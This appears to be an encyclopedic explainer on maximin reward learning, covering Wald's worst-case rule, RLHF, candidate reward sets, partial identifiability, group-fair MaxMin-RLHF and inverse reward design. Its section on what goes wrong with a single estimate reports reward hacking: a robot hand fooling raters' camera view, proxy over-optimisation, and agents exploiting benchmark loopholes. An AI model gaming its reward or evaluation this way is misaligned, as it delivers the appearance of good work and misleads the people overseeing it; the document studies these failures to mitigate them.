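# Maximin reward learning: optimising an AI system for the worst case among candidate reward functions

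## Reward learning and Wald's worst-case rule

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from evidence about their preferences, so that a programmer does not have to specify the goal in full. The evidence may be a demonstration of a task or a choice between two answers. Several accounts of what a person wants usually fit the same behaviour, and maximin reward learning is one way to act under this uncertainty. The system keeps every account that fits the evidence and chooses the course of action whose worst result under any of them is best. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed this rule for statistical decisions in 1939, before reward learning existed.

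### Rewards, policies and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. An agent is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state, partly by chance. A reward function r gives a number to each state and action, saying how good it is. A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions; it may be random, giving each action a probability. The value of a policy under a reward function is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use the standard definition, which amounts to

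V(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where s and a are the states and actions at each step, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over everything left to chance. For a language model most of this machinery drops away. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the value of a policy is the average reward of its responses.

The reward is often a weighted sum of features, w·φ, where φ lists the features of each state and action, and the weights w reflect what people want. The weights then come outside the average, so the policy's value is V(π, r) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. These totals depend only on the policy, so anyone who knows them can calculate its value under any set of weights without running it again.

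For example, a delivery robot might have three policies and an owner who has never said whether the lawn matters. The familiar route produces 50 units of prompt delivery and no trampled lawn. The shortcut produces 100 units of prompt delivery and 60 of trampled lawn. Staying put produces neither. Two reward functions fit what the owner has said. Both give prompt delivery a weight of 1, but r1 gives trampled lawn a weight of 0 and r2 gives it a weight of −1.

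| Policy | Value under r1 | Value under r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 50 | 50 |
| Shortcut | 100 | 40 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Nobody can list by hand the features and weights of a reward function for a language model, so developers learn the reward from people's judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy. The formal account assumes that some reward function captures what the person giving feedback wants.

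In the first step, people compare responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model named Jacob Zuma. Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, and suggested checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer. The next step uses only that preference, not its strength or the reasons for it.

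The second step turns many such choices into a reward model, a trained network that predicts how people would rate a response. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in a new one that produces a single number. They then fit it on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

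P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal rewards give even odds, a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding ten points to every response leaves the probabilities unchanged, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

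In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly on the reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better at the task.

### What goes wrong with a single estimate

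A learned reward model is a proxy for the true reward, and it will be wrong in places. Optimisation favours responses that the model overrates. Suppose a thousand responses are all equally good, and the reward model scores each a few points too high or too low. The top-scoring response is then the one with the largest error in its favour. Searching over more responses finds larger errors. The problem gets worse when training moves the policy towards responses unlike any that people compared, because the data provide little information about their rewards.

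*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the intended task. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat renderings of the three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between their viewpoint and the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) call this kind of failure over-optimisation and describe how the proxy reward typically keeps rising after the true quality has begun to fall.

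*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) isolates the mechanism in a small simulation where both the proxy reward and the true reward of every available response are known. The proxy overrated two responses so much that they had the highest proxy scores. Ordinary training on the proxy settled on those two responses, and the true reward collapsed.

Evidence from full-sized models supports the same conclusion, though less cleanly. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of tool-using agents on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model tuned with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one model family under one protocol, and the survey treats it as only suggestive. Reinforcement learning also does not explain all such behaviour. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Language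 Model Agents* (2026), models scored well on the visible reward and badly on a hidden safety objective before any training on the task, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this.

### Why averaging adds no caution

A designer who distrusts a single estimate could keep several candidates, give each a probability, and choose the policy with the highest average value. It sounds like a hedge. In fact it comes to the same thing as trusting one estimate, the mean of the candidates. Write r̄ for the reward function that gives each state and action its average reward over the candidates. Then

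average of V(π, r) over the candidates = V(π, r̄)

for every policy π. The proof takes two lines. The left side averages twice, first over what may happen when the agent follows π and then over the candidates. The order of the two averages can be swapped, because which reward function is true has no effect on the states the policy reaches. Swapping them puts the average over candidates inside the sum, where it turns each reward into its mean, and the result is the value under r̄. Schwarzer and colleagues prove this for bounded rewards, extending a result that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. An appendix to *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the reason in a clause: value is linear in rewards.

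If the two candidates in the delivery case have equal odds, the mean reward puts a weight of −0.5 on the lawn. The shortcut is then worth 100 − 30 = 70 and the familiar route 50, so the robot takes the shortcut. A robot that was certain the lawn's weight was −0.5 would do the same. The spread between the shortcut's values under the two candidates does not affect the choice. If the shortcut were worth 1,000 under r1 and −860 under r2, its average would still be 70 and the robot would still take it.

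Averaging takes some account of disasters, because a candidate reward function under which a policy is disastrous lowers that policy's mean. But it ranks two policies with the same mean equally, however widely the value of one of them varies across the candidates. The identity also assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. If a robot could stop and ask the owner about the lawn, knowing that it was unsure would help it decide whether to ask.

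### Wald's rule

The worst-case rule leaves the average out. Let R be the candidate set, all the reward functions still treated as possible after the feedback. The rule is:

choose the π that maximises min { V(π, r) : r in R }

The inner minimum finds the candidate reward function that gives a policy its lowest value, which is the policy's worst-case value. This reward function can differ between policies. The outer maximum picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, hence "maximin".

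Wald came to the rule through statistics. He trained as a mathematician in Vienna, lost his post there in 1938 after the Nazis took power in Austria, and spent most of his remaining years at Columbia University in New York. He treated statistics as deciding what to do on incomplete evidence, and described every such problem using a set of possible states of the world, one of them true; a set of decisions; a loss for each decision in each state; and a decision function, which assigns a decision to each possible set of data. The risk of a decision function is its expected loss in a given state. Wald later included the cost of gathering the data in the risk.

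No decision function has the lowest risk in every state. According to Robbins's (1951) review of *Statistical decision functions*, Wald considered two ways to address this problem. If the probabilities of the states are known, the statistician can minimise the average risk. If they are unknown or do not exist, the statistician can choose the decision function with the smallest maximum risk.

*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) finds this second proposal already in Wald's 1939 paper, and *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005) finds the other main concepts there too, though not always under their later names. According to *Abraham Wald* (International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008), opinions differ on how much the proposal owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. Wald himself made the connection to game theory in 1945, when he recast the statistical problem as a game against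 Nature. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), he proved that minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions, and in 1950 he set out the whole theory in a book with the same title.

In the game, the statistician picks a decision function, Nature picks the state of the world, and one side's loss is the other's gain. For reward learning, we can imagine that the designer first fixes a policy. An opponent who has seen the policy then picks the candidate reward function under which it does worst. The opponent need not be real. In a passage of his 1950 book that Giocoli quotes, Wald granted that Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since its choice is unknown. Robbins was less favourable, calling the two approaches extremes of optimism and pessimism and supposing that most statisticians would stand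 somewhere between them.

If loss is value with its sign reversed, Wald's rule of minimising the greatest loss is the same as maximising the smallest value. Wald, however, set the loss of a correct decision at zero. Leonard Savage, another reviewer of the book, therefore measured loss as the shortfall from the best act available in the given state. Under that definition the rule becomes minimax regret, which can choose a different act from maximin. Maximin reward learning uses value itself. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses value, formulating reward hacking as a max–min problem, and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods.

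### The worst case in the delivery example

The lowest value in each row of the table is 50 for the familiar route, 40 for the shortcut and 0 for staying put. Maximin picks the familiar route, which is worth at least 50 if one of the two candidates is the true reward.

The robot cannot improve its worst case by choosing at random. If it takes the shortcut with probability p and the familiar route otherwise, its expected value is 50 + 50p under r1 and 50 − 10p under r2. An even chance gives 75 and 45. The worst case is always r2, and its value falls as p rises, so the best p is zero. Giving some probability to staying put lowers both values. In general, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts, and no part is worth more than 50 under r2, so no policy, random or not, has a worst-case value above 50.

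Randomising helps in other cases. If one policy is worth 100 under r1 and 0 under r2, and another is worth the reverse, each alone has a worst case of 0, but an even mixture is worth 50 under both candidates because each policy does well where the other does badly. In the delivery case, there is no candidate under which the familiar route does badly and the shortcut could compensate. The order of moves makes no difference in that case either. If the opponent had to name a reward first, it would name r2, the robot would choose the familiar route, and the value would again be 50.

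If r1 is true, the guarantee leaves the robot with 50 when it could have had 100. The result known as the price of robustness, which deals with how much value such protection gives up, comes from operations research rather than from Wald. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim published it in 2004.

Each policy's value still takes chance into account, but the rule assigns no probabilities to the candidate reward functions. A robot that averaged over the candidates and gave r1 probability q would value the shortcut at 40 + 60q, so it would prefer the familiar route only if q were below one sixth. The maximin robot takes the familiar route even if the designer is 99.9% sure of r1. Schneeweiss explains that, under suitable conditions, a minimax solution is also the best choice on average for some least favourable set of probabilities. In this example, any q up to one sixth works. Wald used such probabilities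 as a mathematical tool and did not assume that they described anyone's beliefs.

Wald's rule uses no probabilities, so the choice depends entirely on which reward functions are in the set. A candidate with a one-in-a-million chance of being true counts as much as one that is nearly certain. If the owner says the lawn is due to be dug up anyway, r2 is removed from the set, the shortcut's worst case rises from 40 to 100, and the robot crosses the grass.

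## How human feedback narrows the candidate rewards

The owner's remark that the lawn is due to be dug up rules out one candidate, but most feedback is less decisive and leaves a range of reward functions possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint. For instance, if an expert's policy is the best available, the true reward must belong to the set of rewards under which that policy is best. Each further piece of feedback defines another set, and the candidates are the rewards that belong to all of them, so more feedback can shrink the candidate set but never enlarge it.

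The candidate rewards that human feedback rules out depend on the feedback model, an assumption about how the reward a person wants maximised affects their choices or demonstrations. The same demonstration rules out more rewards if we assume a perfect demonstrator than if we assume a merely competent one.

### Demonstrations

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, assume that an expert does almost as well as possible. They keep all the weights w for which this holds:

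{ w : w·μ(π_E) ≥ w·μ(π) − ε for every policy π }

The input is μ(π_E), the feature totals of the expert's policy. The tolerance ε is the most by which the expert's value could fall short of optimal, and it determines the size of the set of candidate rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot has watched its owner take the shortcut. Keep the weight on prompt delivery at 1, and let w be the weight on trampled lawn, somewhere between −1 and 1. The shortcut's reward is 100 + 60w and the familiar route's is 50. If ε is 0, the owner's choice must be the best one, so w is at least −0.83, which rules out r2 because it puts −1 on the lawn. If ε is 10, w can be as low as −1, so r2 remains a candidate. The shortcut's worst case is then 40, so the maximin robot takes the familiar route even though its owner took the shortcut.

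When ε is 0, copying the expert always satisfies the worst-case rule in the expert's own environment, because no policy beats the expert's under any candidate. The rule has an advantage over copying only if the expert may have made mistakes or the agent has to work in a new environment. Huang and colleagues allow for both, and they also combine experts from different environments, each with a separate tolerance, if all the experts want the same features.

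Demonstrations do not limit the scale of the reward, because an expert who is optimal under one reward is also optimal under a thousand times that reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that without some bound on the set of candidate rewards, the worst-case shortfall from the best policy can be infinite whatever the agent does. Designers therefore restrict every reward to a range, such as −1 to 1. Lazzati and Metelli note that it is unclear what bias this choice introduces.

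### Comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, any reward function gives some probability to the choices that people actually made, which is its likelihood, L(r). Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, find the reward r̂ with the highest likelihood in some class of functions, such as neural networks of a given design, and keep every reward in that class that explains the choices nearly as well:

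{ r : log L(r) ≥ log L(r̂) − ζ }

The slack ζ sets the size of the candidate set. Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, and eight prefer A. If d is r(A) − r(B) and P is the resulting chance that A wins, the log-likelihood is 8 log P + 2 log(1 − P). It peaks at −5.00, where P is 0.8 and d is 1.39. With a slack of 1, the set includes every candidate reward whose d gives a log-likelihood of at least −6.00.

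| Comparisons | Preferred A | Slack ζ | Values of d in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.36 to 2.67 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | −0.02 to 3.33 |
| 100 | 80 | 1 | 1.04 to 1.75 |

With ten comparisons and a slack of 1, A is better than B under every candidate, but the margin ranges from slight to large. A slack of 2 adds candidates under which B is as good as A. A hundred comparisons split in the same proportions cuts the range of margins to less than a third of its width.

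Zhan and colleagues set the slack ζ to a constant times log(N/δ), where δ is the accepted risk of leaving out the true reward and N is roughly the number of reward functions in the class that predict noticeably different choices. A richer class needs more slack. The slack grows only slowly with the amount of data, whereas the log-likelihood of a reward that predicts the wrong choices falls further below the maximum as comparisons accumulate. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the class and people choose as the preference model assumes.

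When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a simpler shape will do. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with probability 1 − δ the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate ŵ:

{ w : (w − ŵ)ᵀ V (w − ŵ) ≤ β² }

For each pair of runs that a person compared, x is the difference between their feature totals. The matrix V is the sum of the products xxᵀ, plus a small constant term. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the compared runs differed often and wide elsewhere. If both runs in every pair trampled the same amount of lawn, the person's answers contain no information about the reward weight on trampled lawn. The radius β grows with the number of features and with the confidence required. An improved version of the algorithm uses V to pick the pairs whose answers would be most informative.

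A designer can also treat each comparison as correct and keep only the rewards that rank the preferred run at least as high as the other. This version has no parameter to control the size of the candidate set, and one mistaken answer can exclude the true reward. *Learning from Failures* (2025) adds constraints drawn from failures, each requiring the reward to separate two responses by a margin. It proves that these constraints make the set strictly smaller, which is an improvement only if the true reward also satisfies them.

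*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparison data identify differences in reward only for the comparisons they cover. If a response never appears in the data, only the choice of function class limits the reward that a candidate function can assign to it.

### Proxy rewards and ensembles

Sometimes a designer has written a reward function but does not fully trust it. Inverse reward design, as Huang and colleagues describe it, uses the written reward as evidence and estimates a posterior, a probability distribution over the true reward given that evidence. The planner then works with samples from the posterior:

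{ r₁, …, r_K }, each drawn from P(r | the written reward)

The number of samples, K, determines the size of the candidate set. Each new sample can lower a policy's worst case but cannot raise it, and with enough samples the set will include some very improbable rewards. How cautious the resulting policy is therefore depends partly on how many samples the designer draws.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* does without a posterior. It assumes that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the proxy:

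{ r : the correlation of r with the proxy, under a reference policy, is ρ }

The correlation is measured over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and the definition also fixes the mean and spread of r there. A lower ρ allows candidates that differ more from the proxy. At ρ = 0.5, the proxy accounts for a quarter of the variance in the true reward. The correlation does not constrain rewards for states and actions that the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case candidate can assign them arbitrarily low rewards.

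An ensemble is easier to build. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train N reward models on the same comparisons. A worst-case method could use the trained models themselves as its candidate set:

{ r̂₁, …, r̂_N }

An ensemble of N reward networks gives N candidate rewards. Tu and colleagues rescale the networks' scores and average them into a single reward instead of keeping the candidates separate. An ensemble lacks the coverage guarantee of a likelihood set, so it may contain no network close to the true reward. Networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

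### What more feedback cannot settle

Some uncertainty disappears as data accumulate, as the range for d did in the table. The uncertainty that remains is called partial identifiability. Two reward functions may predict exactly the same feedback, so no amount of it can tell them apart. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identify which changes to a reward function are undetectable from each kind of feedback, even with unlimited data.

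One such change is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole run the added terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking alone.

| Feedback | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
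| The policy of a perfect demonstrator | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping that is equal at all starting states; changes to moves that the agent can never reach |
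| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least the changes in the row above, and multiplying the reward by a positive constant |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of runs | Only changes to impossible moves |

Noisy comparisons give more information about a person's reward function than noiseless ones. A person who never errs always chooses the better option, however small the gap in reward, so their choices show only how they rank the options. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the worse option more often when the gap is smaller, so the frequency of these errors shows the gap's size. That size matters when outcomes are uncertain, because a ranking of three outcomes doesn't show whether someone would prefer the middle one for certain or an even chance of the best and the worst. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise,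 which real people are unlikely to follow perfectly.

Ambiguity is harmless if every remaining candidate leads to the same decision. Most of the feedback in the table is enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where people gave it, but it may not be enough in a new one. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the demonstrations show only that its average reward is 5. The reward could be 10 for reaching X and 0 for Y, or the reverse. In a new environment where the action always leads to X, its reward is 10 under one candidate and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards depend on the next state, the old data may place no limit on an action's expected reward wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

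Candidate rewards that rank policies identically can still make computation harder. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider a choice between two actions with the same consequence, where each reward may be anything from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards affects how policies rank, but the candidates form a square, so an algorithm searching it for the least favourable reward can keep moving between equivalent points. They keep one representative of each equivalent group and prove that every policy's worst-case value stays the same.

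The proof relies on the convention that shaping adds nothing to a policy's value, and the example shows why that matters. Over the full square, every policy has a worst case of 0, because both rewards may be 0. If the representatives all give the second action a reward of 0, the first action's reward ranges from −1 to 1, and the only maximin choice is the second action. If they instead give the two actions opposite rewards, the only maximin choice is an even mixture. Replacing each candidate reward with one that is equivalent when considered individually can therefore change the maximin choice, unless something fixes the rewards' level.

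### Measuring the loss from ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues analyse whether the feedback is sufficient for a task, while Lazzati and Metelli measure how much harm the ambiguity could cause. They define a task by the possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), the harm done by output x if r is the true reward. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and act as if it were true. They propose instead choosing the x with the smallest maximum loss over the candidate set. They call this smallest maximum loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is too large, the designer must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

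When the task is to find a good policy, the proposal's loss is the shortfall from the best policy under r, so the proposal amounts to Savage's minimax regret rather than maximin on value. When the task is to output a reward function, the best answer may not be one of the candidates. For example, if the only two candidates assign an action rewards of 0 and 1, a reward of 0.5 has the smallest maximum error.

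Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles a narrower task, which is to estimate how much better one policy is than another for the person who gave the feedback. It accepts near-optimal demonstrations and noiseless comparisons of runs or policies, and proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate from sampled runs how often each policy visits each state and action, and estimate how the environments used for demonstrations behave.
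2. Find the candidate reward that makes the difference in value as small as possible, and call that difference m.
3. Find the candidate that makes it as large as possible, and call that difference M.
4. Output the midpoint, (M + m)/2, with a maximum error of (M − m)/2.

Steps 2 and 3 are convex problems, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Rob-ReL alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting the penalties for breaking the feedback's constraints. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the loss exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen tolerance, and the reported maximum error is accurate to within the same tolerance. The number of runs needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem, although the bound includes the fifth power of run length. The proof requires that some reward satisfy every constraint by some margin,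 so it does not cover contradictory feedback.

In the small illustrative experiment, an agent travels five steps along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A simulated person, Alice, values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. From one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three comparisons of runs, Rob-ReL computed that this preference lay between −0.62 and 1.02. It therefore output the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary candidate could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

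The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred. The experiment used exact values for the policies and the environment, so it did not test the guarantee for finite data.

### Uncertainty about one reward and disagreement between people

So far we have assumed that there is one true reward. But the earlier hundred comparisons, in which A won eighty times, could have come from people who all slightly prefer A and sometimes choose B by mistake, or from eighty people who always choose A and twenty who always choose B. Without a record of who chose what, the data are identical. The Bradley–Terry model fits a reward difference of 1.39 in both cases, although in the second case no individual has that reward difference.

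Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, address the second case. They prove that a policy trained on a single reward must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, and that their lower bound on the shortfall rises as the group's share of the data falls. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis with controlled preference data. Chakraborty and colleagues propose giving each group u its own reward r_u and training the language model to

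maximise min { V(π, r_u) : u is a group } − β × (distance of π from the starting model)

Apart from the penalty, this is Wald's formula, but the minimum has a different meaning. Under uncertainty, only one candidate is true, and further evidence may rule out the others. Under disagreement, each reward is true for a different group, so more evidence can make the estimates of the rewards more accurate but gives no reason to drop any of them. The case for the minimum also differs. It rests on the egalitarian principle from social choice theory (the study of collective decisions) that society should maximise the welfare of whoever is worst off. Critics of maximin under uncertainty can object that the least favourable candidate is improbable. The corresponding objection to MaxMin-RLHF is that it counts a group of ten people as much as a group of ten thousand.

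The method must first discover the groups. It starts with a fixed number of reward models, assigns each person to the model that best explains their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. Then, at each training step, it finds the group with the lowest value and updates the language model towards that group's reward.

The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate people with different tastes. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the other group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The grouping procedure sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds. In tests on three datasets with Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model in 55.6% to 60% of comparisons judged by the minority's taste. Training on a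 single reward with a ten-to-one majority beat it in only 45% to 46%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on all three datasets. The majority lost nothing in these tests, which suggests that the simulated tastes were largely compatible and that groups with opposing tastes would be a harder test.

When a group supplies little data, its reward model is a poor estimate, so its true reward remains uncertain. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF performs much worse when the data are unbalanced. It addresses this by learning traits that the groups share, so that data from the majority also improve the estimate for the minority. This method outperformed MaxMin-RLHF in almost all the paper's experiments. A designer could also build a separate set of candidate rewards for each group and take the minimum over all groups and candidates.

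Other successors replace the strict minimum with changing weights. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) studies federated training, in which each group's data stay with that group. It compares the minimum, average and maximum of the groups' rewards with an adaptive scheme that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly. The adaptive scheme served the worst-off group better than averaging did, and that group's score did not collapse as it did under the maximum. Neither result shows an improvement over the minimum. *APPA* (2026) also adapts its weights, and reports both the average and the lowest group score. Each group's score is an average over questions, so a group can still score well when the model fails it badly on a few questions.

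All these methods compare rewards across groups, but choices between responses don't determine the absolute level of each group's reward. If one group's level is set high enough, that group may never have the lowest value, in which case its reward has no effect on training.

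## The baseline for comparing rewards, and why the agent may do nothing

Levels also cause trouble when the candidates all describe what one person might want. Add a constant to the value of every policy under one candidate, and that candidate still ranks the policies in the same order, with the same gaps between them. But the constant can change which candidate is least favourable. Here is the delivery example before and after adding 70 to every value under r2:

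| Values under r1 and r2 | Familiar route | Shortcut | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 and 50 | 100 and 40 | Familiar route |
| With 70 added under r2 | 50 and 120 | 100 and 110 | Shortcut |

Under r2, the familiar route still scores 10 more than the shortcut. But both policies now score lowest under r1, so r2 has no effect on the choice. A robot that averaged over the candidates would choose as before, because the constant raises every policy's average by the same amount.

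Scale also matters. If we keep the zero fixed and multiply r2 by 3, the familiar route is worth 150 under r2 and the shortcut 120. The worst case is then 50 for the familiar route and 100 for the shortcut, both under r1, so the robot again takes the shortcut. The minimum is therefore meaningful only if the candidates share a zero and a scale.

Noisy comparisons provide some information about the scale of a reward function, because people make more errors when the gap in reward is smaller, but they provide none about where its zero lies.

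### Why comparisons require a baseline policy

For a language model, the unknown constant can be different for every prompt. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that adding any number c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the reward r(x, y) doesn't change the predicted choices between responses. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that comparisons of complete runs also identify rewards only through differences in total reward.

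An algorithm searching for the least favourable reward can use this freedom to subtract a constant from a candidate, which lowers the value of every policy without contradicting the data. If nothing limits the constant, every policy has a worst case of minus infinity. If the designer restricts rewards to a range, the worst case depends partly on where the range ends.

Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring each policy against a baseline policy π_b. Their rule is:

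choose the π that maximises min { V(π, r) − V(π_b, r) : r in R }

Any constant added to r cancels because it appears in both the policy's value and the baseline's. The baseline policy scores 0 under every candidate reward, so the policy with the best worst case scores at least 0 under all of them. If the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

The recommended baseline is the behaviour that produced one of the two runs in each comparison. Using it guarantees a result at least as good as that behaviour, and the designer can estimate the baseline's value by averaging over the recorded runs. Zhan and colleagues also bound how far the chosen policy can fall short of a better target policy. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, and it is larger when the comparisons contain little information about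 the difference between the target and the baseline.

More recent work on language models makes the same correction under other names. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures value relative to a "calibration policy". *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the correction to an ensemble of models. For each prompt, it subtracts each model's average score on recorded responses from that model's scores, then takes the minimum across the models. Without the subtraction, a model that scored everything low would determine the minimum by itself.

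The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. This table gives each policy's worst-case gain over three possible baselines in the original delivery example:

| Baseline | Familiar route | Shortcut | Stay put | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 50 | 40 | 0 | Familiar route |
| Familiar route | 0 | −10 | −50 | Familiar route |
| Shortcut | −50 | 0 | −100 | Shortcut |

If the baseline is the shortcut, switching to the familiar route would gain 10 under r2 but lose 50 under r1, so the robot keeps to the shortcut. It likewise keeps to the familiar route if that is the baseline. A policy has a positive worst-case gain only if it beats the baseline under every candidate, and each added candidate makes that harder. When there are many candidates, the agent will often follow the baseline.

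### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered the baseline problem in *Inverse Reward Design* while trying to protect a robot from its designer's oversights. In their example, Alice programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on maps with dirt and grass terrain. Rob then comes across lava, which Alice never thought about, and her reward function gives Rob no reason to avoid it.

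Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read the written reward in the light of the maps Alice had in mind, and assume that she tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour on those maps. If w̃ stands for the weights she wrote and w for the true ones, the posterior is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(λ w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w. φ̃ denotes the feature totals Rob would collect on the training map by following the written reward, so w·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour. λ expresses how good a designer Alice is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops the posterior from favouring weights that make all behaviour look good, and it means that adding a constant to the features on the training map leaves the posterior unchanged.

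Rob can't step on lava if the training map has none, so the lava total is zero for every reward function Alice could have written. The weight on lava then has no effect on the exponential or Z(w), and its posterior is the same as its prior. Rob therefore treats lava as possibly terrible and possibly excellent. Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every possible reward function. One approximation uses a sample of reward functions, and another treats the written reward as if it were λ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

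The posterior alone doesn't keep Rob off the lava. Planning for the average reward would use only the mean weight on lava, which could easily be close to zero. Rob instead draws a sample of weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. It can do this in two ways:

- **Per trajectory:** find the path whose total reward is highest under the sampled weights that are worst for that whole path.
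- **Per time step:** give each cell its lowest reward under any sampled weights, and find the path with the highest sum.

The second method is more cautious, because the opponent may change the reward at every step. Suppose a path crosses one cell of ice and one of mud. One sample gives ice 1 and mud −1, and another gives the reverse. The path is worth 0 under either sample, so its worst case per trajectory is 0. Taking the worst case at each time step gives −1 for each cell, for a total of −2, which neither sample assigns to the path.

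The more cautious per-step method was nevertheless substantially more reliable in the paper's preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that its extra pessimism makes up for having too few samples. The per-step method needs only one sample in which lava is bad, one in which some other terrain is bad, and so on, whereas the per-trajectory method needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

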